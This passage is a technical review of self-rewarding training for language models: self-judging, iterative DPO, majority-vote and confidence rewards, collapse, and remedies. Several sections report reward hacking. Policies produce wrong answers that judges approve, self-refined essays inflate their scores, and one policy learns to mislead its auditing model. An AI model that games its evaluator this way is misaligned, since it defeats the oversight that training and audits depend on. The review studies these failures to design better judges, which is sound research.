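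Each round of this method needs two training runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two of its rounds with four ordinary ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9%, against 19.9% for the ordinary loop. Most of the gain came from the old rejected answers, since using them alone gave 25.7% over four rounds.

Like the fixed opponents in contest rewards, these old answers stop the lower end of the comparison from rising, but the policy soon overtakes them. A strong signal prevents stalling but can still cause drift. Using old answers can also make the two compared answers differ in length as well as quality. On Llama 3.2 3B, the second round raised the raw win rate from 5.7% to 8.2% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 4.8% to 3.4%. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, as did Llama 3.1 8B when a separate 13-billion-parameter judge did the grading. The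 Llama 3.1 8B raw rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%.

### Sudden losses

In the Llama 3 8B run, both win rates fell in the third round, so longer answers can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues saw an even larger fall with their own method, DICE, which uses the implicit reward as the judge and resets the reference policy every round. The length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B rose from 18.2% to 25.1% and then 27.6%, before falling to 20.6%. Zephyr 7B's rose from 12.7% to 19.0% and then 20.7%, before falling to 14.0%.

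They point out that they reused the same prompts in every round, and suspect that fresh ones would help. The mathematics of the implicit reward suggests another cause. If the reward is β log(πₜ/πₜ₋₁) and the reference policy is πₜ, the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty gives

πₜ₊₁(y) is proportional to πₜ(y) × πₜ(y)/πₜ₋₁(y)

The ideal update repeats the previous one. If an answer's odds against another tripled in the last round, they triple again in the next. The reward therefore adds nothing to what the model learned from human preferences before the loop began, and any errors in that first step grow with each repetition. Training on best-against-worst pairs only approximates this update, but the formula would explain why a little more of the same update helped and a lot more did harm.

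Chen and colleagues added two safeguards. The first was a length penalty. Without it, the preferred answers in the first round averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Their prompted judge showed no such bias, so the problem depends on the judge. The second safeguard was mixing in some of the original human preference pairs, which raised the best result from 18.9% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 26.9% to 27.6% for Llama. Neither safeguard prevented the third-round losses, although both models remained above their starting points.

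Collapse can be more severe, as in *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), which uses repeated preference training to help models absorb information from new texts. In one setting, the number of distinct outputs per 100 samples fell from 82 to 5 between the second and fourth rounds, while accuracy stayed at about 36%. In another, accuracy fell from 35.1% to 6.7% in a single round, yet 99 of 100 outputs were still distinct. Monitoring either accuracy or variety alone would have missed one of these failures.

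### A convergence proof with confidence as the reward

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the theoretical case for these loops in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They prove that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. The reward in their theory is not a written grade but the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives to an answer:

rₜ(y) = log πₜ(y)

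By this measure, the best answer is whichever one the model is already most likely to give. Each round maximises the reward with a KL penalty toward the current policy. In the notation used earlier, the exact optimum is

πₜ₊₁(y) is proportional to πₜ(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 20%. The probability of the first wrong answer grows to 66% after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three. If the most likely answer had been the right one, the same three rounds would have raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 98%. The process can therefore be very useful for a model that usually favors the right answer but gives it inconsistently, but it makes a model that favors a wrong answer give that answer more often.

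The main theorem bounds the chance that, on a random prompt, the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. With n samples per round and T rounds, the bound is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ₀ measures how hesitant the first model is. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up, and c is the smallest probability that any model in the run gives to its most likely answer on any prompt. Only the second term in the brackets contains κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues also prove that, in hard cases, a single round from a hesitant model must often fail, and they conclude that repeated rounds can overcome such a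 start.

The bound supports less than that, because c covers the first model too. If that model gives its most likely answer a probability of 1% on every prompt, κ₀ is 100 and √κ₀ is 10. But c is then at most 0.01, so 1/√c is at least 10. In general, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, so the term that fades is never larger than the term that stays, and any number of further rounds can improve the guarantee by at most a factor of two. The example with squared probabilities shows that confidence can grow very fast when the updates are exact, but the theorem doesn't show that training from limited samples overcomes a poor starting model.

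Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself rather than fit it to an outside preference. This limits how far the theory can explain the 2024 results. A model that grades its answers against written criteria can score an answer highly even if it rarely produces it, and DPO can then make that answer more common. Under the reward in the theorem, however, a rare answer always scores below a common one, so the loop can't favor the rare answer even when it is better.

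## When the judge approves more and accuracy stays the same

Most of the self-rewarding runs above used another language model to measure progress, and that model may share the self-judge's mistakes. In school mathematics, progress can be measured with an answer key instead. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own verdicts and checked those verdicts against a key the model never saw. The share of answers the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

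### The hidden-key audit

Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, was both the main policy and the judge. It went through two rounds of self-rewarding training, each on 128 GSM8K questions. As the judge, it scored each answer and its short explanation between 0 and 1, with 0.5 or more counting as approval. Each DPO pair contained one approved answer and one rejected answer. Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by switching off its reasoning mode and making it reply in a fixed format.

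The audit compared the policy's final answers to the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with the dataset's own key. The key never appeared in a prompt or affected training, so the policy could not adapt to it. Averaged over three random seeds, the judge's approval rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer, five-round runs audited on 128 questions, approval stayed around 90% and accuracy again showed no clear change.

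A control run supports the view that the reward is responsible. Zhou kept the algorithm and data the same but used the answer key to choose the preferred answers. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between approval and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. When the judge chose the preferred answers, approval rose by 14 points in the same comparison and accuracy stayed flat.

### The gap and its ceiling

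Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge approves, and f the share of wrong answers that it approves. Then

approval rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f

gap = approval rate − a = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

Before training, the judge approved 96.4% of the right answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones, so the gap between its approval rate and the model's accuracy was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. After training, the gap was 0.735. About two-thirds of that final gap existed before training because the judge was already far too lenient, and training added the rest.

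The gap is largest when the judge approves everything, and it then equals 1 − a. Zhou calls this ceiling falsifiable, but that is true only if a is the accuracy before training, because accuracy could then fall and push the gap above 1 − a. If a is the policy's current accuracy, the ceiling holds by arithmetic, since an approval rate can't exceed 100%. The more useful finding is how close the gap comes to the ceiling in different settings.

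| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling (points) | Gap after training (points) | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | not reported |

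TruthfulQA is a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions. The negative gap means that the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly approved, and Zhou found no inflation on this set. With full reasoning on mathematics, the gap was small mainly because the policy made few mistakes, and the judge still approved more than half of them.

The most dramatic numbers thus come from a handicap that Zhou imposed, but low accuracy also occurs without one. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning freely, solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems, and as judge it approved 44.5% of its own wrong programs. When Zhou sampled 16 programs per problem and kept one that the judge approved, the gap between approval and accuracy grew to 59 points, from 20 with a single program. The share passing hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Selection alone can therefore widen the gap, since no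 training took place.

Training doesn't always create a gap between approval and accuracy. With Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker effect than Qwen, probably because it approved only 13% of its own wrong answers to begin with.

### The answers changed and the standard did not

Approval became weaker evidence that an answer was right. At the rates above, about 28% of approved answers were right before training and about 21% afterwards, barely more than the 20% of all answers that were right. In a self-judging loop, this drift could happen because the judge becomes more lenient or because the model's mistakes become more convincing.

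To test whether the judge had become more lenient or the wrong answers had become easier to approve, Zhou froze the starting model as judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after training. On the 128-question sample, the frozen judge's approval of wrong answers rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion one and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion one. The number of wrong answers hardly changed. Since the frozen judge's standard couldn't change, the wrong answers themselves had become easier to approve.

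The cause is less clear, because no single change in style fits both models. Qwen's wrongly approved answers became shorter on average, with a tidy structure and faulty arithmetic. In the Gemma runs with inflated approval, answers became longer, and the share cut off by the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%.

Zhou attributes the rise in approval to judges scoring how plausible an answer looks when they have no reference answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) provides some independent support from tests that involved no training. Adding an ordinary explanation to wrong answers lowered the rejection rate of 14 judges by an average of 12.7 percentage points, and explanations written to persuade had no larger effect. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the same answer in 36%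 to 39% of cases, compared with 10% for an explanation with no supporting content.

### Other judges and panels

If the policy had only learned the quirks of its own judge, a different model should have caught the mistakes. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to judges that weren't used in training. The table shows results from one seed. The last column is the approval rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, so zero would mean that the judge approves both equally often.

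| Judge | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Lead of right answers, before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the self-judge) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 31.3 → 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 36.0 → 10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 37.7 → 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 27.0 → 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 20.7 → 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must approve | 43.8% → 55.2% | 31.1 → 8.6 |

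The panel in the last row is as strict as a panel of three can be, but it still approved 55% of the wrong answers. The average over three seeds was 65%. The panel approved substantially fewer wrong answers than the self-judge, but it also rejected more than a third of the right answers and was hardly stricter than Llama alone.

Zhou attributes the failure to a blind spot that the judges share. Suppose every judge is more likely to approve an answer the more plausible it looks. Then as wrong answers become more plausible, the panel will approve more of them, whether approval requires one vote, a majority or all. The same is true of any voting rule in which an extra vote for approval can never cause a rejection. The argument is sound on that assumption, and the judges' errors did overlap. But most of the failure came from each judge being too lenient on its own. Even if their errors had been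 independent, the panel would have approved 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%, of the wrong answers.

After training against the panel, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the panel's false approval rate rose from 41% to 73%. The rate for Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Overlapping errors matter more when the individual judges are fairly accurate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged φ = 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

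k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could not bring the total above 1/φ, about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent judges predicted about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Someone choosing a judge in advance wouldn't know which was best, so a panel may still be a reasonable hedge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that the median of three was not clearly better than the best single judge on any of seven test sets.

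### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first tried telling the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject when unsure. After training, the judge still approved 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted an approval only if the two answers matched. The judge could still see the policy's answer. False approvals fell to 1.2%. This test used 128 questions with about 90 wrong answers, so the count fell from roughly 65 to one. On the full test set, a judge that never saw the policy's answer approved about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

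The rule works because a wrong answer now passes only if the judge makes the same mistake by itself, so a convincing explanation no longer helps. If the judge can solve a share s of the problems the policy got wrong, it can approve at most 1 − s of those wrong answers. Qwen3-4B solved 93% as a judge, so the limit was 7%. The measured rate was lower because when the judge also got a problem wrong, its answer usually differed from the policy's.

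Since 71.9% is far above 7%, Zhou concludes that the shown answer had leaked into the judge's "own" solution under the first instruction. That follows only if the judge solved the problem as told. If it skipped the work and approved what looked right, the number would be the same. The effect of order is also hard to separate from the effect of extra reasoning. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problem first had 2,048 and its reasoning mode on.

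When used as a training reward, the blind version approved none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds. The method prevented inflation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed flat.

The judge must be able to do the task, and here it had an unusual advantage. The same model solved 93% of the problems as judge and 21% as policy, because only the policy had its reasoning suppressed. When a policy already reasons as well as it can, its self-judge has no such advantage, and the two will more often make the same mistakes. The programming experiment also suggests that the judge's ability matters. Having the judge answer first reduced the gap after selection from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

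In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the method on larger commercial models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs for each small Python task, in rounds that each built on the two best programs so far. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

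| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Answer-first judge, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

The judge's own solution to the second task was wrong and passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks. In one run, the programs settled at exactly that pass rate while the overall score was 0.99. Even the clean result on the first task involved some luck, since Opus solved that task in only one of three separate attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three, and as an ordinary judge it let only 4 bad programs through.

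Only two of the four tasks were informative, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges, but the result is what we would expect from Zhou's limit. Gozel also checked the default judging templates in eight widely used software packages and found that none of the 24 relevant templates makes the judge answer the problem itself first. Nine include an instruction to work through the problem with the candidate's answer already in view, much like the instruction that failed in Zhou's test.

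### Essays refined and scored by the same model

Two years earlier, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had reported score inflation without any training. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played both author and judge for 23 college application essays. The judge commented on each essay and scored it from 1 to 10 on a written rubric, the author revised it, and the cycle ran five times. Human raters scored every version on the same rubric without knowing its history.

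With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last revision. Human raters agreed with the judge about continued improvement only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4's scores were inflated too, but the human scores also rose in the later revisions.

This resembles Zhou's result, but here the judge's scoring drifted. Pan and colleagues also gave each essay to a fresh copy of the judge with the same rubric and no record of the earlier versions. With GPT-3.5, the fresh judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. The essays hadn't become deceptive enough to fool the fresh judge, so the inflation came from judging inside the shared conversation. When author and judge saw different numbers of earlier versions, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. A fresh judge would have been a good remedy in this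 experiment, but in Zhou's, fresh judges approved the mistakes as well.

### Tasks without an answer key

Answering first doesn't carry over directly to essays or medical explanations, because they have no final number to match. A judge could write its own essay, but a good essay may look nothing like it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that showing a judge a reference answer helps when only one answer is acceptable but does harm when many are. However, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that without a reference, judges' scores crowd near the top of the scale. In *QUEST* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, about half of the answers scored close to the maximum when the judge had no reference. Judges can also have the wrong preferences from the start. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), standard judges preferred model-written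 sections of academic papers to the experts' own in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons.

Without an answer key, researchers usually check the training judge against a stronger judge, or occasionally against people. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, which a frozen copy of the starting model graded using a rubric drawn from a published paper on the same problem. The policy couldn't see the rubric. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, so self-grading with outside criteria can produce real improvement. But the experts evaluated a version from step 100. After about step 120, the self-assigned grades kept rising but began to diverge from those given by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Goel and colleagues noticed that later plans contained more superfluous detail.

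In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a sharper split between judges on medical questions. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A consistently harsher judge could explain the gap between the scores, but not why one fell while the other rose. The stronger judge's errors could also have changed as the answers did, so the fall doesn't prove that the answers got worse. Scoring a random subset of the criteria at each step reduced the decline but didn't stop it.

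A better training judge reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of criteria newly satisfied according to the training judge that three stronger judges all rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Yet models that judged overall quality without a rubric still preferred the untrained policy to the one trained with the better judge. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness.

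The stronger judge can fail as an auditor too. In Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, GPT-OSS-120B labelled the data for training smaller judges and later audited the policies trained on them. When the small judges scored without reasoning, most policies reached the top reward of 9, but the auditor's scores eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this. When the small judges reasoned first, the auditor's scores rose as well, but the Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to mislead the auditor instead of doing the task. It did so in all 100 examples that Liu and colleagues inspected. The same policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

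## Agreement and confidence as substitutes for correctness

If a policy can learn to mislead its judge, a developer can try training without one. When a problem has a short final answer, the developer can instead use how many of the policy's samples agree and how confident the model was in each. Both tend to correlate with correctness, and both take almost no extra compute because relative grading already requires several samples. Training on these signals works well at first, often about as well as training on correct answers. On large sets of problems, however, training has usually collapsed eventually, and it is still unclear whether this can be avoided.

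### Rewards from votes and probabilities

A majority-vote reward gives 1 to every answer that reaches the group's most common result and 0 to the others. If eight answers reach 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 7 and 30, the five 12s earn 1 whether or not 12 is right, and the average reward is 0.625. This average can rise during training, unlike the average win rate in a contest, but it measures only agreement, so a model that makes the same mistake every time averages 1.

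The argument for voting is that a model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If the policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always be right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that majority answers were more accurate than single answers on all three of their test sets, so the policy can learn from the vote.

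Confidence rewards come from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens as it wrote them. The simplest is the probability of the whole text, and the convergence proof by Fu and colleagues used its logarithm as the reward. Others average a quantity over the tokens, such as entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Lower entropy gives a higher reward.

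### The sharpening step

Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the right answer has 30%, and the group is large enough for the wrong answer to win the vote. It earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. By the earlier formula for the optimum under a KL penalty of strength β, the majority answer's probability p becomes

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The wrong answer's odds grow by a factor of e^(1/β). With β = 1, they rise from 0.67 to 1.81, which is a probability of 64%. If the developer makes this policy the new reference and repeats the vote, the wrong answer rises to 83%, and repeating the process once more brings it to 93%. Over the three rounds, the right answer falls from 30% to 18%, 8% and 3%.

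He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive this step and prove that repeating it leads to a policy that gives only the initial majority answer. They assume that the vote returns the same winner every time and that each update raises the winner's probability. The second assumption is too weak as stated, because a probability can keep rising yet level off at 70%. The proof needs each update to cover a reasonable part of the distance to the optimum.

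A fixed reference policy would keep the probability of the wrong answer at 64%, but Shafayat and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, at which the formula multiplies the odds by e^1000.

Sharpening alone doesn't explain a collapse in accuracy. Suppose a policy averages 45% accuracy on 100 problems, and the right answer is its most common answer on 60 of them. Complete sharpening would raise its accuracy across the 100 problems to 60% and leave it there. For accuracy to fall to near zero, the majority answers must change, and the theorem assumes they don't. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that they did change in its experiments, where the accuracy of the majority labels fell steadily before the policy's performance dropped sharply.

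### From early gains to one answer for everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority-vote reward, sampling 32 answers to each of 16 problems per step, and compared it with the same model trained on correct answers. They used three training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection released with the algorithm of that name. They tested the models on three other sets of competition problems.

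At its best, the vote-trained model roughly doubled the original model's accuracy, whichever set it trained on. When trained on MATH or AIME, it matched a model trained on correct answers. When trained on DAPO, it kept pace at first, but its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at three-quarters of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then declined. After 1,200 steps, it answered practically every problem with a few incoherent words and a final answer of 1. Its training reward jumped just as its test accuracy collapsed. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and so did the 7B model on MATH when training went beyond two passes through the data.

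Shafayat and colleagues explain that a model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every problem. It can also do so by answering every problem correctly, or by giving a different fixed wrong answer to each one. The reward alone therefore doesn't explain why training should end with the same answer to every problem.

He and colleagues wanted to know whether better settings or another reward would prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five rewards, tuning the settings for each.

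| Reward | What raises it | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole text | Answers became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetitive text |

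The last three failures follow from the formulas. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it, which favors short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that penalty, but the model can then raise the average by adding predictable text, such as repeats of what it has just written.

He and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable choices for majority voting, collapse still came at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

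In one experiment, 25 copies of the model were each trained on a different problem, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's first preference, right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. Even the two corrections came from confidence the model already had, since the most confident of the eight sampled answers was usually right from early on, although the answer built from the most likely token at each step was wrong.

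### Small sets and test-time training

Whether training collapsed depended strongly on the number of problems. He et al. trained with majority voting for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. Training stayed stable on sets of 32 and 128 but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Across three random seeds, it never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

This makes the method attractive for test-time training, in which a developer trains the model on the problems it has to solve, without their answers. On the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition, accuracy rose and then held steady, and it also improved on AIME 2024, which the model hadn't trained on. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the policy soon gives one answer per problem, after which every reward in a group is equal and the updates stop. The gain over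 a majority vote from the untrained model was modest.

He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority vote was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes was right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. This is good evidence that wrong votes on a few problems needn't damage the model, but it does little to show that they teach mathematics. Earlier work that He and colleagues cite attributes the early gains from such rewards to the model learning the expected output format.

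A model's average accuracy can also hold steady or rise while its answers become less varied. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied test-time majority voting to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on five mathematics sets. The average accuracy of a single answer rose from 27.6% to 33.2%, while the chance that at least one of several answers was right fell from 46.3% to 37.0%. Ye and colleagues average the two measures and describe the result as a decline in accuracy, but only the second measure fell. The model answered more consistently but lost some correct answers it used to find occasionally.

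### Labels used sparingly

A developer with a few correct answers can use them to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and measured accuracy on them during training. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other test sets, so the checkpoint that scored best on them was close to the best on the other sets too. The correct answers were never used in the reward, but measuring accuracy against them revealed when the model's answers had begun to get worse, which the training reward could not.

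Early stopping preserves the model's peak accuracy but doesn't raise it, and on DAPO that peak was a quarter below the result of training with correct answers. A developer who tracks only single-answer accuracy may also stop after the model's answers have lost much of their variety.

Two other remedies used no correct answers. In one, Shafayat and colleagues took majority answers from the original model and kept them as labels throughout training. Some labels were wrong, but they no longer changed with the policy. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as the ordinary method's peak. In the other, they trained only on the third of DAPO where the original model's samples agreed most. Accuracy held steady for three passes and came close to what training on the full set with correct answers achieved. They expect that longer training could still cause collapse.

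He and colleagues propose using the collapse as a measurement. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers, and measuring the time to collapse took less than a fifth as many tokens as the ordinary training. They define collapse as the point where the rewards' agreement with the correct answers drops below 1%, so measuring it requires labels, although they say the method needs none.

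### Self-verification on an easy-to-check task

Confidence and agreement add no information beyond what a model already expressed in its answers. Asking the model to check an answer can add information if checking is easier than solving. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right expression may take many attempts, but checking one takes a line of arithmetic. The policy wrote solutions and judged each one right or wrong, and these judgments were used as the reward.

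Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them. They then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. Both base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, ended well above the same models trained on trajectory-level entropy. A 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions started above 60% accuracy and passed 80%. It did well with two checking prompts, whereas the base model of the same size succeeded with only one.

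He and colleagues class this as an external reward, but the policy still produces the verdict, so it is judging itself on a task that suits self-judging. The result is promising for tasks of this kind and fits Zhou's finding that a judge resists convincing mistakes when it can work out the answer itself. Majority voting would have been a stronger comparison than entropy, which was one of the rewards that failed fastest.

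### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for the early gains. Each training step combines updates from many problems, all of which change the same parameters. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes in the same direction as other wrong votes.

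To test this, they recorded the gradient of each sampled answer and calculated the update that each reward would have produced from the same samples. They compared the directions of these updates by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. After correcting for sampling noise, the cosine between the update from rewarding the majority answer and the update from rewarding the correct answer was 1 within the margin of error on all five models.

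The next test separates the number of errors from their pattern. When Wilson and colleagues reversed about 20% of the correct rewards at random, the corrected cosine stayed at about 1, because random errors cancel across a batch. When they reversed the same share according to answer length, it fell to 0.29, because errors with a common pattern add up. At about 30%, the length rule produced an update that pointed slightly away from the correct one.

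Equal directions at each step still led to different results. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with training on correct answers. The errors from successive steps also had a small component in common, so they built up slightly faster than independent errors would. The runs were too short to show a collapse, but one could begin with this buildup.

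### How problems pull one another toward the same answer

In October 2026, Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposed an explanation for why large sets collapse. In his model, each of N problems has two possible answers, A and B, and the log-odds of A on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i. The parameter v affects all problems alike, as a general habit of preferring one answer would, and λ sets how strong that effect is. With three samples and a majority vote, the average push on a problem where A has probability p is

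F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

It favours A when p is above one half and B when p is below. With a learning rate of η, the expected change per step is

change in zᵢ = (η/N) × F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

The first term is the sharpening from before. It shrinks as N grows, because each step can include only some of the problems. The second term doesn't shrink, because every problem in every batch updates v.

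Suppose half the problems lean toward A, with p = 0.6, and half toward B, with p = 0.4. The pushes on v are +0.048 and −0.048, which average to zero, so v doesn't move. If sampling noise then raises the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.42, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039. Their average is +0.009, so v moves further toward A and the tilt grows. If the problems had started at 0.9 and 0.1, the same shift in log-odds would have given an average of about −0.003, and the tilt would have shrunk. The switch from growing to shrinking occurs at starting probabilities of 0.21 and 0.79.

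Collapse is therefore a race. Sharpening moves the problems out of the unstable range, but it takes longer when there are more of them, and the tilt keeps growing in the meantime. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F₀))

where δ is the size of the initial tilt, F₀ is the push at the starting confidence, and F* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the threshold was about 540 problems. Well above it, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance, as the reward approached 1. Models that started outside the unstable range never collapsed, even with ten times as much training. The closeness of 540 to the range that He and colleagues found is a coincidence, since Ding chose λ freely and the threshold varies with its square.

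Ding then trained a small Transformer to identify which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version built so that no parameter could push all answers the same way never collapsed, and adding such a parameter brought collapse back. This is strong causal evidence for the mechanism in that network. However, measurements on the untrained policy correctly predicted whether a run would collapse in only 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse would have. In one condition where the theory predicted almost no risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. The coupling between problems changes as a network learns, and he did not test a pretrained language model.

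Some results from language models do fit the account. In He and colleagues' experiments, base models started less certain than fine-tuned ones and collapsed sooner. The easy third of DAPO contained fewer problems, and the model was more confident about them. Labels fixed in advance should also help. In Ding's model, the push toward a fixed label is p(1 − p), so after the tilt to 0.62 and 0.42 the pushes are +0.236 and −0.244, and their average now works against the tilt.

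Ye and colleagues provide the most direct support. They kept a reward based on votes but blocked its gradient at the tokens of the final answer, so training could change only the reasoning and formatting around them. A habit such as always answering 1 is easiest to learn at those tokens. With the block, accuracy stayed close to that of training on correct answers for ten passes through 7,500 problems, and without it the collapse returned. Letting a quarter of the gradient through was still safe, but half led to a gradual decline and three-quarters to a rapid one. Across nine benchmarks, the full method averaged 43.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 43.9% for training on correct answers and 41.4% for the best checkpoint of ordinary majority voting. Ye and colleagues didn't measure the coupling between problems, and their largest model in these comparisons had 7 billion parameters.

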